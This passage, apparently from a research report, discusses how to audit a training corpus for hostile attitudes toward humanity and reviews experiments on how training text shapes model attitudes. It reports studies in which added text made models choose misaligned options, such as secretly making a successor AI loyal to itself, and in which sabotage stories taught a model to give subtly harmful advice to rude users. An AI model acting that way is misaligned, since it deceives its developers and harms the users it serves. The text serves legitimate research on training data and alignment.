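The large group contains only about 5% of the hostile documents but produces half of the variance. Each expert label there represents 0.095% of the corpus, compared with 0.005% in the likely group. Experts reading 1,000 documents from the large group would find 0.1 hostile ones on average. In about nine audits out of ten, they would find none and report a hostile share of 0.19%. In nearly all the others, they would find one and report about 0.29%.

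If an audit finds no hostile documents in its sample of the large group, the standard error is also misleading, because the formula gives that group zero variance when p is zero. Finding none among 1,000 documents is still compatible with a share of up to about 0.3% of the group (the usual 95% limit is 3/n), or 0.28% of the whole corpus. The auditor can't rule out that the filter missed more hostile documents than it caught, so the audit should publish this limit next to the estimate.

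An equal split happens to be almost ideal here. The best allocation gives each group labels in proportion to its share of the corpus times the standard deviation of its labels, √(p(1 − p)), and this product is about 0.0095 for both groups. But the auditor doesn't know p beforehand. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) start with a uniform sample and adjust the allocation as the labels come in, while giving every document a minimum chance of selection.

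Gao and colleagues' intervals also remain valid whenever the auditor stops labeling. Ordinary intervals assume that the auditor fixed the number of labels in advance, and an auditor who instead stops at the first hostile document in the large group will overestimate the share. In a test on people's preferences between chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval ten percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best alternative. An interval that wide is useless for an attitude found in 0.2% of documents, and the reduction in labels may not carry over to the narrower intervals such an attitude requires.

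### What classifier errors do to a rare label

It is tempting to skip the experts and let a model label everything. Suppose that the model's recall is 80% and its false positive rate (FPR) is 1%, which sounds respectable. In the same corpus, it would flag

0.8 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 99.8% ≈ 1.16%

of the documents, nearly six times the true share. About six in seven of the flagged documents would be false positives, because there are 499 harmless documents for every hostile one.

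The adjusted count, an old remedy, reverses this calculation:

p = (observed − FPR) / (recall − FPR)

Here (1.16% − 1%) / (80% − 1%) recovers the true share of 0.2%. But the numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers, so a slight error in the false positive rate can change the result greatly. If the auditor believes the rate is 0.9%, the formula gives 0.33%. At 1.1% it gives 0.07%, and at 1.2% the estimated share is negative.

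Measuring the false positive rate to within 0.1 percentage points (one standard error) takes about 9,900 expert labels on harmless documents. With 2,000 labels, the adjusted count has a standard error of about 0.28 points, even if the auditor knows the recall exactly. Counting the hostile documents among 2,000 that experts have labeled, without using the model, would be nearly three times as precise.

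The method is still used for more common labels. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) used it to correct the share of chatbot answers that judge models had classed as authoritarian. The paper repeatedly resampled both the answers and the human-labeled test data, so its intervals include uncertainty about the judges' error rates. In one test with open-ended answers, the corrected share for the model EuroLLM 9B was 52.1%, with an interval from 33% to 100%. An interval that wide for something found in about half the answers suggests that the method would work poorly for something found in one document in 500.

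The adjusted count also assumes that the error rates from the test set hold for the corpus, which is unlikely if the test set consists of near misses or blunt misanthropy.

### Correcting the model with a random sample

Newer methods avoid this assumption by checking the model on a random sample of the corpus itself. Prediction-powered inference works in three steps:

1. The model labels every document, and the auditor takes the average of its labels.
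2. Experts label a random sample of the same documents, without seeing the model's answers.
3. The auditor calculates the average error in the sample (expert label minus model label) and adds it to the average from the first step.

In the example, the model's average is 1.158%. Experts checking 2,000 randomly chosen documents would, on average, overturn 20 false positives and find 0.8 missed cases. The average error is (0.8 − 20) / 2,000, or −0.96 percentage points, and adding it to the model's average brings the estimate back to 0.2%. On average, this correction removes the model's error, however inaccurate the model is. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists disease prevalence and ratings of toxic text among the method's uses.

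However, the number of false positives in the sample varies by four or five from one sample to the next, which gives the estimate a standard error of 0.23 points. That is again worse than using the expert labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version with a weight, λ, for how much to rely on the model:

estimate = λ × (average model label) + average of (expert label − λ × model label)

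Setting λ = 0 gives the plain expert estimate, and setting λ = 1 gives the three-step version. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and with the best λ its variance is never greater than that of the plain expert estimate. In the example, the best λ is about 0.14, which lowers the standard error to 0.094 points.

That is a small improvement on 0.10. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that explains why. The number of expert labels needed falls by a fraction of roughly R², the share of the variation in expert labels that the model's labels explain. Here R² is only 0.11, because so many of the flagged documents are false positives. The auditor would therefore need only about one in nine fewer expert labels, even with a model that looks good on a balanced test set.

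Design-based supervised learning achieves more because the experts can read some kinds of documents more often than others. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, replace each document's label with a corrected one:

corrected label = g + (R / π) × (Y − g)

Here g is a prediction of the expert's label, Y is the expert's label, and R is 1 if an expert read the document and 0 if not. The auditor sets π, the probability that an expert reads the document, in advance. If no expert reads the document, the corrected label is g. If an expert does, the auditor divides the error, Y − g, by π and adds the result to g. Dividing by π makes the error also account for errors in similar documents that nobody read. The average of the corrected labels is the estimated share.

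The prediction g can be the language model's label. Egami and colleagues instead train a second, smaller model to predict the expert's label from the language model's label and other facts about the document. They split the documents into groups and predict the labels in each group with a model trained on the other groups, so no document's expert label influences its own prediction.

In a corpus of one million documents, for instance, the model flags about 11,580 as hostile. Experts read 1,000 of these (π ≈ 0.086) and 1,000 of the other 988,420 (π ≈ 0.001). If they reject 862 of the flagged documents they read, each rejection lowers the estimated number of hostile documents by 11.58, to a total of about 1,600. Each hostile document they find among the unflagged ones raises the estimate by 988, so finding just one would bring it to about 2,590, compared with a true total of 2,000.

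The choice of groups matters a great deal, as these calculations for the same corpus show:

| Use of 2,000 expert labels | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Measure the false positive rate, then use the adjusted count | 0.28 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 0.23 |
| Uniform sample, no model | 0.10 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 0.094 |
| Half on the flagged 1.16%, half on the rest | 0.064 |
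| Half on the filter's likely 5%, half on the rest | 0.043 |

Recall matters more than precision when dividing a corpus for sampling, which is why the filter in the last row does better than the model in the row above it. Only 3.8% of the documents the filter selects are hostile, compared with 14% of those the model flags. But the filter misses 5% of the hostile documents, while the model misses 20%, and the missed documents fall in the group where each expert label has a very large weight.

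Egami and colleagues tested their method on tasks from social science, with 100 expert labels for each. On a misinformation task, the language model was right 77.6% of the time. The share calculated from its raw labels was off by nine percentage points, and its 95% intervals contained the true share in only 0.6% of trials. After correction, the bias disappeared and the intervals contained the true share in 96.2% of trials. The typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. On a toxicity task, where the model was right only 56.6% of the time, the corrected estimate's typical error was 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. The correction removes a poor model's bias, but the model's labels then add little precision.

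Neither method requires the model to be accurate or even unbiased. Basic prediction-powered inference assumes that the expert-labeled documents are a random sample of the population. Design-based supervised learning allows unequal selection probabilities, but the auditor must know them, and each must be above zero. Choosing documents for labeling by keyword search violates this last requirement, because documents without the keywords can't be selected. Both methods also assume that the expert labels are correct.

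Their intervals also rely on a normal approximation that needs a reasonable number of positive cases in the sample, which is a serious weakness for rare attitudes. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Pro-Active Inference* with 142,404 credit card transactions, of which 223 (0.16%) were fraudulent. They tested three methods that check a transaction more often when a model is unsure about it. With 2.5% of the transactions checked, the methods' 95% intervals contained the true share in only 63%, 65% and 82% of trials, compared with 92% for both prediction-powered inference and plain uniform sampling.

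The researchers suspect that the model's confident mistakes were the cause. It gave 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%, so the three methods seldom chose them. A sample that contains none of these frauds underestimates both the total and the uncertainty of the estimate. Misanthropic jokes could cause the same problem in a corpus audit if the filter gives them a high probability of being harmless. Sampling by the model's uncertainty also isn't reliably efficient when the outcome is common. On seven other datasets the intervals were sound, but the researchers' own method was less precise than uniform sampling on two of them. Sampling from a few fixed groups is safer for a first audit.

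### When the expert labels are wrong

If experts misread bitter jokes the same way the model does, every method described so far will reproduce the mistake. A majority vote among several ordinary coders doesn't solve this, because a passage that confuses one coder often confuses the others.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, add another layer of checking. A model scores all the documents, two coders label a random sample, and an expert reviews a random part of that sample. The expert's decisions correct the coders' labels, and the corrected labels then correct the model's. Both corrections use the same formula as before, so the auditor has to know both the probability that a document is sampled and the probability that the expert reviews it.

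The method was tested in simulations with 50,000 documents, about 43% of them positive. In the scenario described as realistic, majority votes gave estimates that were nearly right on average, but the 95% intervals contained the true share in only 57% of trials. With expert review of a quarter of the sample, the figure was 95%. The new method's typical error was 1.70 percentage points, compared with 1.93 for a method that used only the expert-reviewed cases. When the coders were very unreliable and expert review was scarce, the coders' labels did almost nothing to improve the estimates.

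Chew and Williams recommend reviewing some cases on which the coders agree, but reviewing disagreements more often. Without any review of agreements, a mistake that both coders make would go undetected. They found that reviewing 10% to 25% of the sample worked well, but when an attitude is rare, a single correction can greatly inflate the estimate. In the stratified example, each document sampled from the large group represents 950 documents in a corpus of one million. If an expert reviews one in 20 of the documents that both coders call harmless, a single overturned label adds 19,000 documents to the estimated hostile total. That is 1.9% of the corpus, more than nine times the true hostile share.

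The expert should therefore read all the sampled documents from the large group. The expert can save time by reading only some of those from the likely group, where each document represents only 50 others.

As in the protest simulation, any bias the experts share still goes straight into the estimate. When careful readers disagree about what a passage means, the auditor can run the whole calculation once for each expert.

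Asking a model the same question repeatedly is no substitute for more readers, because a model that takes a joke literally the first time will usually do so again. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models judge ten times whether each answer to a reasoning question matched a reference answer. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the ten judgements carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. They estimated that no number of repetitions would have carried more information than two independent judgements.

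They also show that a judging model's error rates can be estimated from repeated judgements without human labels, if the statistical model allows for this correlation and the judging model accepts true cases much more often than false ones. That could help where experts are unavailable. But Zhang and Martinez note that methods based on a random sample of expert labels need fewer assumptions when the aim is only to estimate a share, as it is here.

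### A recommended design

An auditor should begin with the mixture as trained and draw a large weighted sample, such as 500,000 documents, for the model to label. The filter and labeller from the classification pipeline then divide these into three groups, and experts read a random sample from each. The table continues the invented example, assuming that the labeller finds 80% of the hostile documents that pass the filter and wrongly flags 5% of the others that pass.

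| Group | Share of corpus | Hostile share of group | Expert labels | Hostile documents expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the filter, labeled hostile | 0.4% | 39% | 1,000 | 387 |
| Passes the filter, labeled not hostile | 4.6% | 0.8% | 1,000 | 8 |
| Discarded by the filter | 95% | 0.01% | 2,000 | 0.2 |

These 4,000 labels give a standard error of about 0.026 percentage points, or an interval from roughly 0.15% to 0.25%. Half the labels go to the discarded text, where the experts will probably find nothing hostile. If so, the 95% upper limit for hostile documents in that group is about 0.14% of the corpus. Lowering the limit to 0.02% would take about 14,000 labels. That is a lot of reading, but no less laborious method can show that the filter isn't missing a whole kind of misanthropy.

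The same design works for goodwill and disregard, but the auditor should check the filter and the allocation separately for each label, because the filter may miss implicit disregard more often than open hostility.

The main results are how much of the corpus is about humans as a kind and what share of that text takes each stance. The auditor should report both with uncertainty intervals, by document, by token and by training pass. For disregard, the auditor should also report the rate among passages where human welfare is at stake.

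Estimating the hostile share for each source type takes many labels. If the auditor spreads 4,000 labels evenly over six source types with similar hostile shares, the estimate for each type has a standard error of about 0.063 percentage points. That is enough to distinguish a source with 0.1% hostile documents from one with 0.4%, but not from one with 0.2%. It is better to choose a few types in advance, such as forums, news, fiction and academic papers, and to take a large enough sample of each.

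An option that requires less labeling is to estimate how often each model score is correct across the whole corpus and apply those rates to every source. Pinterest uses shared rates in this way across its experiments. In one test of a content filter, the estimated reduction in the targeted content was 27% using the shared rates and 19% using direct labeling. The mismatch could be worse in a corpus, since a high hostility score may usually be right for a forum post but usually wrong for a villain's speech in a novel.

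The audit should also divide the hostile passages by voice and by whether the author endorses the attitude. The first group provides 387 hostile documents. The experts find only eight in the second group, although it contains about a fifth of all the hostile documents, and its hostile documents may well include more irony and more fictional villains. After weighting, if a voice accounts for half of the hostile documents, the interval for its share would extend at least eight percentage points either way.

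The auditor should publish the raw counts for each group, the selection probabilities, the expert labels, and the recall and false positive rate estimated from those labels. Other researchers could then recalculate the shares with different weights or leave out a website they distrust.

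## Experiments on which features of training text change model attitudes

To find out whether hostile passages in a corpus affect a model, researchers have to change the training text, keep everything else as similar as they can, and test the resulting models. Several teams have done this by altering text about AI systems, animals, ecosystems or a government, or by writing stories about individual people. None of them altered text about humans as a kind, so their results are indirect evidence about what an audit of attitudes toward humanity should count.

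Training a model from scratch is expensive, so most of these teams fine-tuned an existing model, meaning they trained it a little further on a small collection of new text. Some experiments also involve midtraining, a shorter stage at the end of pretraining in which developers use selected, higher-quality text.

### Text about AI systems

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch for *Alignment Pretraining*, at about $35,000 each. The models had 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text, and midtraining used another 50 billion tokens.

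One model was trained on this text unaltered. For another, a keyword filter removed text about AI, including negative portrayals of intelligent machines such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text. Two more models were trained on the unaltered text plus model-written documents about AIs facing high-stakes decisions. The AIs behaved well in one set of documents and misbehaved in the other. Each set made up about 1% of the training tokens.

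The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two options. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can either make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI itself. The score is how often a model picks the misaligned option, which serves the AI's own ends against its developers' wishes.

Many of the scenarios closely resembled the added documents. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents of each kind describing similar situations. They generated none for the 1,503 questions based on textbooks, so those questions are a better test of whether the effect generalizes.

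| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misbehaving AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misbehaving AIs added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
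| Well-behaved AIs added in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 14% |

For the last column, the researchers told the models that they were helpful, honest and harmless assistants.

Adding 1% of text about well-behaved AIs changed the models' choices more than removing 9% of the corpus did. If attitudes toward humanity work the same way, an audit that counted only hostile text would leave out the favorable text, which has the larger effect. The filter also removed friendly and neutral discussion of AI, so it mainly changed how often the corpus discussed AI rather than the balance of attitudes toward it. The fall from 45% to 31% therefore doesn't show that hostile portrayals caused the difference.

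The evidence that text about misbehaving AIs makes a model worse is less clear. A score of 51% is too close to the 50% expected from random guessing to show a preference for misbehavior. On the textbook questions, the added text made no difference. The text had a much stronger effect when the researchers added it in a short extra run after midtraining, with the base model picking the misaligned option 73.5% of the time.

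Post-training reversed the order of some of these results. The model exposed to text about misbehaving AIs throughout its training fell from 51% to 21%, well below the 34% of the model trained on unaltered text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. But when they added such text only in midtraining, and used about a tenth as much of it, the model still scored 42% after post-training, worse than the model trained on unaltered text. The same kind of text can evidently make an assistant better or worse depending on when it appears in training, so an audit should report counts separately for pretraining and midtraining.

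All the added documents were about AIs, not humans. An AI character that resists shutdown needn't despise people, and an essay on human wickedness has little in common with a report on a well-behaved machine. The experiment therefore gives no direct evidence that misanthropic text makes a model misbehave. It does give a reason to record how AI characters treat people. The definition of the target leaves this out, so the audit could miss a story about a ship's computer that kills its crew if the story never mentions humankind.

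The researchers also tried fiction, for instance by rewriting *Huckleberry Finn* to include a happy and steadfast AI companion. These stories reduced misaligned choices much less than the documents about high-stakes decisions. It isn't clear whether this was because most of the words in a novel go to plot, scenery and other characters, or because the stories were less like the test questions. Either way, the same number of tokens can have different effects depending on the kind of text.

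The base models hardly differed in their answers to questions about general personality traits such as agreeableness. The one trained on text about well-behaved AIs scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of the differences in such traits.

### Human characters in stories

A model can also pick up traits from stories that have no AIs in them. In its first experiment, *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks for help with an everyday problem and another gives good advice. In 100 of the stories (1.7%), the person asking for help suddenly insults the helper, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice.

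The researchers then had another model play a user who asked the trained assistant for advice. The assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations when the user became rude halfway through, but never when the user stayed polite. A version trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice to 0.9% of rude users. None of the test situations had appeared in the stories, and the assistant still behaved as an AI, so it wasn't simply continuing a story. The pattern also appeared in Kimi-K2.6, another large model, although it sometimes gave rude users harmful advice even without training on the sabotage stories.

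These stories show a helpful person secretly harming someone who has been rude. Nobody in them has to express an opinion of humanity, so an audit limited to explicit statements would miss them. This kind of text belongs under treatment.

Looking at how characters treat people may still be too narrow, because a model can also pick up attitudes that no character states or acts on. In another experiment, researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories in which a helper always gives good advice about spreadsheets, but the narration hints at how the helper feels about the work, for example by describing fingers that pause over the keyboard. The model was then asked to choose between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone. It chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time if the helpers had seemed to like spreadsheets, 43% if the stories were neutral, and 16% if the helpers had seemed to dislike them.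 A novelist could convey contempt for people in the same way, through a character who smiles at everyone but wipes her hand after each handshake.

Some types of character influenced the model more than others. The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories with helpful characters and 4,000 with characters of another type, such as dismissive ones, and gave each type a different quirk. For instance, when told not to do something, the helpful characters might start talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. The assistant showed the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of test conversations and the dismissive characters' quirk in about 10%. The researchers also swapped the quirks to make sure that bees weren't easier to learn than crows.

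The gap was smaller, about 30% to 20%, when the two types of character were equally polite but one gave help and the other asked for it. Coders should therefore record a character's manner and role separately. The model had also learned the quirks of the less influential characters. When instructed to play a dismissive character, it showed the dismissive characters' quirk more often than the other one. A cruel character might have little effect on the default assistant but still affect what the model does when a user asks it to be cruel.

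The social status of characters also affected what the model learned. In stories that were otherwise alike, GPT-4.1 picked up the quirks of helpers with links to elite universities 49.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for helpers from less prestigious ones. Status had a similar effect on a moral belief, tested with stories in which a character argues for putting either future generations or people alive today first. The model favored future generations in 54.8% of its open-ended answers when the elite characters did, but in only 21.1% when the elite characters favored people alive today. A professor's essay on why humanity deserves to die out may therefore influence an assistant more than an anonymous comment with the same message, though nobody has tested this.

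Training on arguments for both sides can also change a model's answers. Before training, GPT-4.1 chose a future-focused charity over a present-focused one 16.3% of the time. After training on stories that defended both positions, with the universities assigned at random, it did so 69.2% of the time. Its open-ended answers hardly changed, so the shift may be a quirk of the forced-choice test. Still, an auditor shouldn't assume that text with an even balance of attitudes leaves a model's attitudes unchanged.

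In preliminary tests, stories about AI characters didn't influence the assistant significantly more than stories about people. The researchers think their results complicate the persona selection model, the idea that post-training selects one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate. Given these results, an audit should look for characters who behave like an assistant, whether they are human or AI.

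These results come from artificial stories, usually in a format where a user asks for a story and the assistant writes it. This format might make the assistant more likely to take on a character's traits. The researchers found a similar pattern when they trained a base model directly on the stories, but the effect was much weaker when they mixed in text resembling a pretraining corpus.

### From animals to humans

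Compassion for animals is closer to the attitudes toward humanity that an audit would measure, because it concerns whole kinds of beings. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on about 2,500 documents that associate concern for animals with good results. One document is a grant proposal for research on calming cats in animal hospitals. They trained another copy of the model on a similar number of questions about animals, each paired with a compassionate answer.

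Both models then answered 26 questions about situations involving animals, such as how a city should relocate a colony of foxes. A language model graded the answers. The model trained on documents scored 77% and the one trained on questions and answers scored 40%. However, the documents were much longer and contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens, so this doesn't show that documents are a better way to teach compassion.

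After ordinary training on 2,500 unrelated examples, the scores were 48% and 42%. After 5,000, both models scored about 52%. The model trained on questions and answers had improved its score even though it had seen no more text about animals, so the test presumably measures skill at answering questions as well as compassion.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh also report that a model trained on documents about animal welfare showed significantly more compassion toward humans than one trained on documents about urban density, even after later training on unrelated text. If compassion does spread from animals to humans in this way, an audit of text about humanity would miss some of the text that shapes a model's attitude toward people. It could even misclassify some of that text as harmful to that attitude. For example, an exposé of a slaughterhouse may express a low opinion of humans while teaching the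 model compassion that extends to them.

But the evidence for this is weak. The human benchmark had few questions, and only five were about compassion for humans. One of these is about how a parent should respond to a teenager who has come out as transgender, and a kind answer shows concern for one family rather than an opinion of humankind. The models' answers were also often incoherent. The control model scored 45% on the animal questions, while the model without extra training scored about 10%. Training on any long documents evidently raised the scores, and the animal documents may have been better practice for the test.

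Another experiment compared two sets of 5,400 documents. One praised concern for animals without mentioning AI, and the other added that helpful, harmless and honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for non-human beings. The second set made the model noticeably more compassionate toward animals. This fits the results on text about AIs and suggests that an audit should separately count passages that link AI to an attitude toward humans, such as "any truly intelligent machine would see that we aren't worth keeping."

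### Assertions, descriptions and facts

Two passages can have the same labels in the codebook and still affect a model differently because of how they are written. For *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) wrote 1,000 pairs of short passages about animals, 100 for each of ten features, such as moral vocabulary or first-person narration. The passages in each pair had the same subject, but only one had the feature. For each feature, they fine-tuned one copy of a base model on the 100 passages that had it and another on the 100 that didn't. They did this five times each with Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B.

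The test had 50 questions, each with two prepared answers. Both answers mentioned the animals' welfare in nearly the same words, but only one concluded in the animals' favor. The researchers measured how much more probability the model gave that answer than the other. Because the vocabulary matched, a model couldn't score well just by having learned words such as "suffering". In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers had measured only how well the models predicted text about animal welfare, and most of the apparent effects disappeared once they matched the vocabulary of the training passages.

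On the smaller model, seven features strengthened the preference for the pro-animal answer: confident claims, moral vocabulary, emotional words, evaluative language, narrative structure, severe harm and events in the present. Hedging and concrete sensory detail weakened it. First-person narration made no difference. On the larger model, nine of the ten effects were in the same direction as on the smaller model, but only six were statistically significant. The effect of confident claims shrank from 0.192 to 0.013 on the preference scale, and that of moral vocabulary from 0.174 to 0.073.

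Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model learns a position from text that asserts it, but learns only the scene from text that describes a scene. Some features don't fit this explanation well. In one "confident" passage, sensors have conclusively confirmed that an animal is trapped in a ventilation shaft, which is a definite factual claim but not a position on the animal's welfare. Confidence and hedging are also almost the same contrast in reverse, so they shouldn't count as two separate findings.

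Both base models already preferred the pro-animal answer on 48 of the 50 questions. Most of the fine-tuning weakened that preference in the smaller model, whichever passages it used. The smaller model scored 0.77 before fine-tuning, 0.69 after fine-tuning on the confident passages, and 0.50 after fine-tuning on the tentative ones. So for most features, the experiment shows which kind of writing weakened an existing attitude less, but it doesn't show which kind creates one.

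An audit could still record whether a passage asserts an attitude or leaves the reader to infer it. Passages would often combine features that had opposite effects in this study. The grief-filled account of a famine, for example, contains severe harm and emotion, which strengthened the models' preference, and concrete detail, which weakened it. Each pair of passages differed in only one feature, so the results can't show their combined effect.

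Other experiments suggest that training text can change a model's attitudes without stating an attitude explicitly. The animal documents in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's study deliberately avoided moral demands and presented concern for welfare as something competent institutions take for granted. The spreadsheet stories conveyed a preference through body language alone. The animal documents' effect might still come from an explicit claim, since they stated confidently that considering animals' welfare leads to better results, but this explanation doesn't apply to the spreadsheet stories.

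Northen and Wang (2026), in *Teach reality, not ethics*, tried to change models' decisions by teaching them facts. They had a language model rewrite research papers as 934 documents about how human welfare, living systems and AI depend on one another. The corpus also included other text to preserve the models' existing abilities, and totaled about 12 million tokens. They fine-tuned five open models on versions of this corpus, then tested them on decisions where a model could meet a target by damaging an ecosystem. In the hardest tests, the operator threatened to shut the model down or told it to ignore side effects.

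Llama 3.3 70B made 70 harmful choices out of 300 before training and none afterwards. Qwen3.6-27B went from 105 to 3, but Qwen3-30B-A3B only went from 109 to 85. The trained version of Qwen3.6-27B also did better on a task where it had to decide whether to finance building projects without being told that they would harm nature. When told in its instructions that it would be shut down for missing a financing target, it declined 72% of the harmful projects, compared with 16% for the original model. However, the trained model also invented facts more often and was too cautious about sound projects.

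To check whether the ecological content mattered, the researchers wrote a similar set of control documents with no living systems in them. They tested these controls on only one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model chose the option that was good for everyone in 55% of scenarios before training, 82.5% after the ecological documents and 42.5% after the control documents. The researchers ran each experiment once and didn't compare factual documents with openly moral ones. The results therefore support teaching facts, but they don't show that factual documents work better than moral ones.

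Most of this corpus would probably receive no attitude label in an audit. A sentence such as "The marsh filters the water that the city drinks" explains why destroying the marsh would hurt people, but expresses neither esteem nor goodwill. An audit could record whether a passage presents harm to people as a cost, even if it expresses no wish for their welfare. Coders already have to ask whether human welfare is at stake when they identify disregard, so this wouldn't add much work.

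Northen and Wang worried that their corpus might teach models to value nature above people, so they removed anything that presented human absence or hardship as a good outcome. They then tested the models with a scenario in which children would go hungry unless the model drew on an ecologically costly food source. Both the original models and the trained models for which they report results fed the children at every level of pressure. The test shows that the corpus did no harm in this situation, but not whether the rule against misanthropic text made any difference, because nobody trained a model on a corpus built without the rule.

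### Attitudes toward a government

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the best example of a corpus count and a training experiment supporting each other. Waight and colleagues measured how much Chinese state-coordinated news was in a corpus and then trained a model on more of it, whereas Ceron and colleagues had only a correlation between corpora and models.

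They searched about 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus of web pages, for long passages that also appeared in news scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found matches in 1.64% of the documents. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Similarly, an audit might find hostility to humanity in only 0.2% of all documents but in a large share of those about human extinction or robot uprisings.

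Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. An auditor who judged documents by their source would have missed the rest. An audit of attitudes toward humanity could use the same kind of text matching to find out whether its hostile passages come from thousands of authors or from a few widely copied essays.

The researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on one of three sets of Chinese text: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news about the same topics from the same dates, or random web pages containing neither kind of news. After each run, they applied ordinary post-training in English. They then asked the models 144 questions about China and compared the answers with those of the original model.

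After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favorable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. All three sets of text made the answers more favorable, but the scripted news had the largest effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it said China is a democratic country.

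The two kinds of news covered similar events, so the difference between their effects probably comes from how the articles presented those events. An audit that measured only frequency would miss such a difference.

The effect of the scripted news also depended on the language of the question. It was strongest in Chinese, weaker in Japanese and weaker still in Korean, which shares fewer written tokens with Chinese than Japanese does. Commercial models showed a related pattern. When GPT-3.5 answered the same questions about China in Chinese and in English, human raters judged the Chinese answer more favorable to China's government 75% of the time. An audit of English text may therefore be a poor guide to what a model writes in other languages, and auditors should report results for each language separately.

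The result may not carry over to attitudes toward humanity. Llama 2 was trained on relatively little Chinese text, so a few thousand articles could make a big difference, whereas every large model is trained on a vast amount of text about people. Waight and colleagues also expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, repeats the same phrasing and dominates an underrepresented language. No institution coordinates misanthropic writing, and people express misanthropy in many ways and languages. A single misanthropic document may therefore have much less effect than a scripted news article.

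### What an audit should record

The codebook already records who holds an attitude and whether the author endorses it. These experiments give reasons to add how the passage conveys the attitude and how much the person or character resembles an assistant. Four invented passages show how this could work:

| Passage | How it conveys the attitude | Who holds it | Resemblance to an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
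| "'People are selfish, so plan for that,' the doctor told her patient kindly." | Assertion | Human character | High |
| "ppl are trash lol" | Assertion | Anonymous author | Low |
| "The ship's computer wished the crew good night and shut off their air." | Action | AI character | High |
| "Nobody on the platform moved when the old man fell." | Description | Group of people | Low |

Only the doctor and the anonymous author talk about humans as a kind. The other two passages fall outside the target, so they belong in a separate count of how characters treat people. An auditor could make this count on a smaller sample, because ordinary fiction and news contain more examples than it would be practical to label.

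To judge resemblance, coders could ask whether a character gives help or advice, is polite, and seems knowledgeable. They should answer from the character's behavior before any betrayal. The helpers in the sabotage stories were influential partly because they had been so helpful, and a coder who looked only at their harmful advice would rate their resemblance low.

The auditor should publish these counts separately and not combine them into a single weighted score. In one experiment, assistant-like characters had five times as much influence as dismissive ones, but the stories were about bees and crows. Nobody knows how much weight to give a character's attitude toward people, such as a kind doctor's belief that people are selfish.

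### Conflicting results and small training runs

The effects lasted longer in some experiments than in others. Tice and colleagues found that the benefit of training on text about well-behaved AIs lasted through post-training on more than two million conversations. In Brazilek and Tidmarsh's study of animal compassion, training on 5,000 unrelated examples erased the advantage of documents over questions and answers. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training explains the difference, since they added their documents to a model that had already been through post-training. The amount of text could matter just as much, since Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens, roughly a thousand times as many as Brazilek and Tidmarsh.

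Results on stories also conflict. Fiction about virtuous AIs had much less effect than direct accounts of their decisions, yet a hundred short stories were enough to give GPT-4.1 a harmful habit. Those stories were little more than conversations between a helper and someone seeking help, so they resembled the test, whereas the rewritten novels contained much besides the AI's good deeds. Until someone tests ordinary novels, an auditor can't tell whether a misanthropic villain in a long book has any effect on an assistant.

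The main weakness of this evidence is that most of it comes from small training runs in which little other text diluted the new text. Each copy of a model in the study of assertion and description read only about 14,000 characters, less than many magazine articles. Even in the experiment where 1.7% of the stories showed sabotage, the rest were similar stories about helpers, not the mixture of recipes, news and computer code found in a pretraining corpus. Only Tice and colleagues mixed their text into that kind of corpus throughout pretraining, where it made up 1% of the tokens. They could train only one model for each condition, so nobody knows how much the results would vary if they repeated the experiment.

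## Which audit results would change expectations about models

Suppose an auditor finds four friendly passages about humankind for every hostile one. The implications for a model depend on how training text shapes attitudes, and there are three serious accounts of this. On the balance account, a model tends toward the attitude that is more common in its corpus. On the selection account, post-training selects one of the many characters in the corpus, so only some speakers matter. On the later-training account, a model learns from its corpus to predict attitudes without adopting them, and post-training determines how it treats people.

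### The balance account

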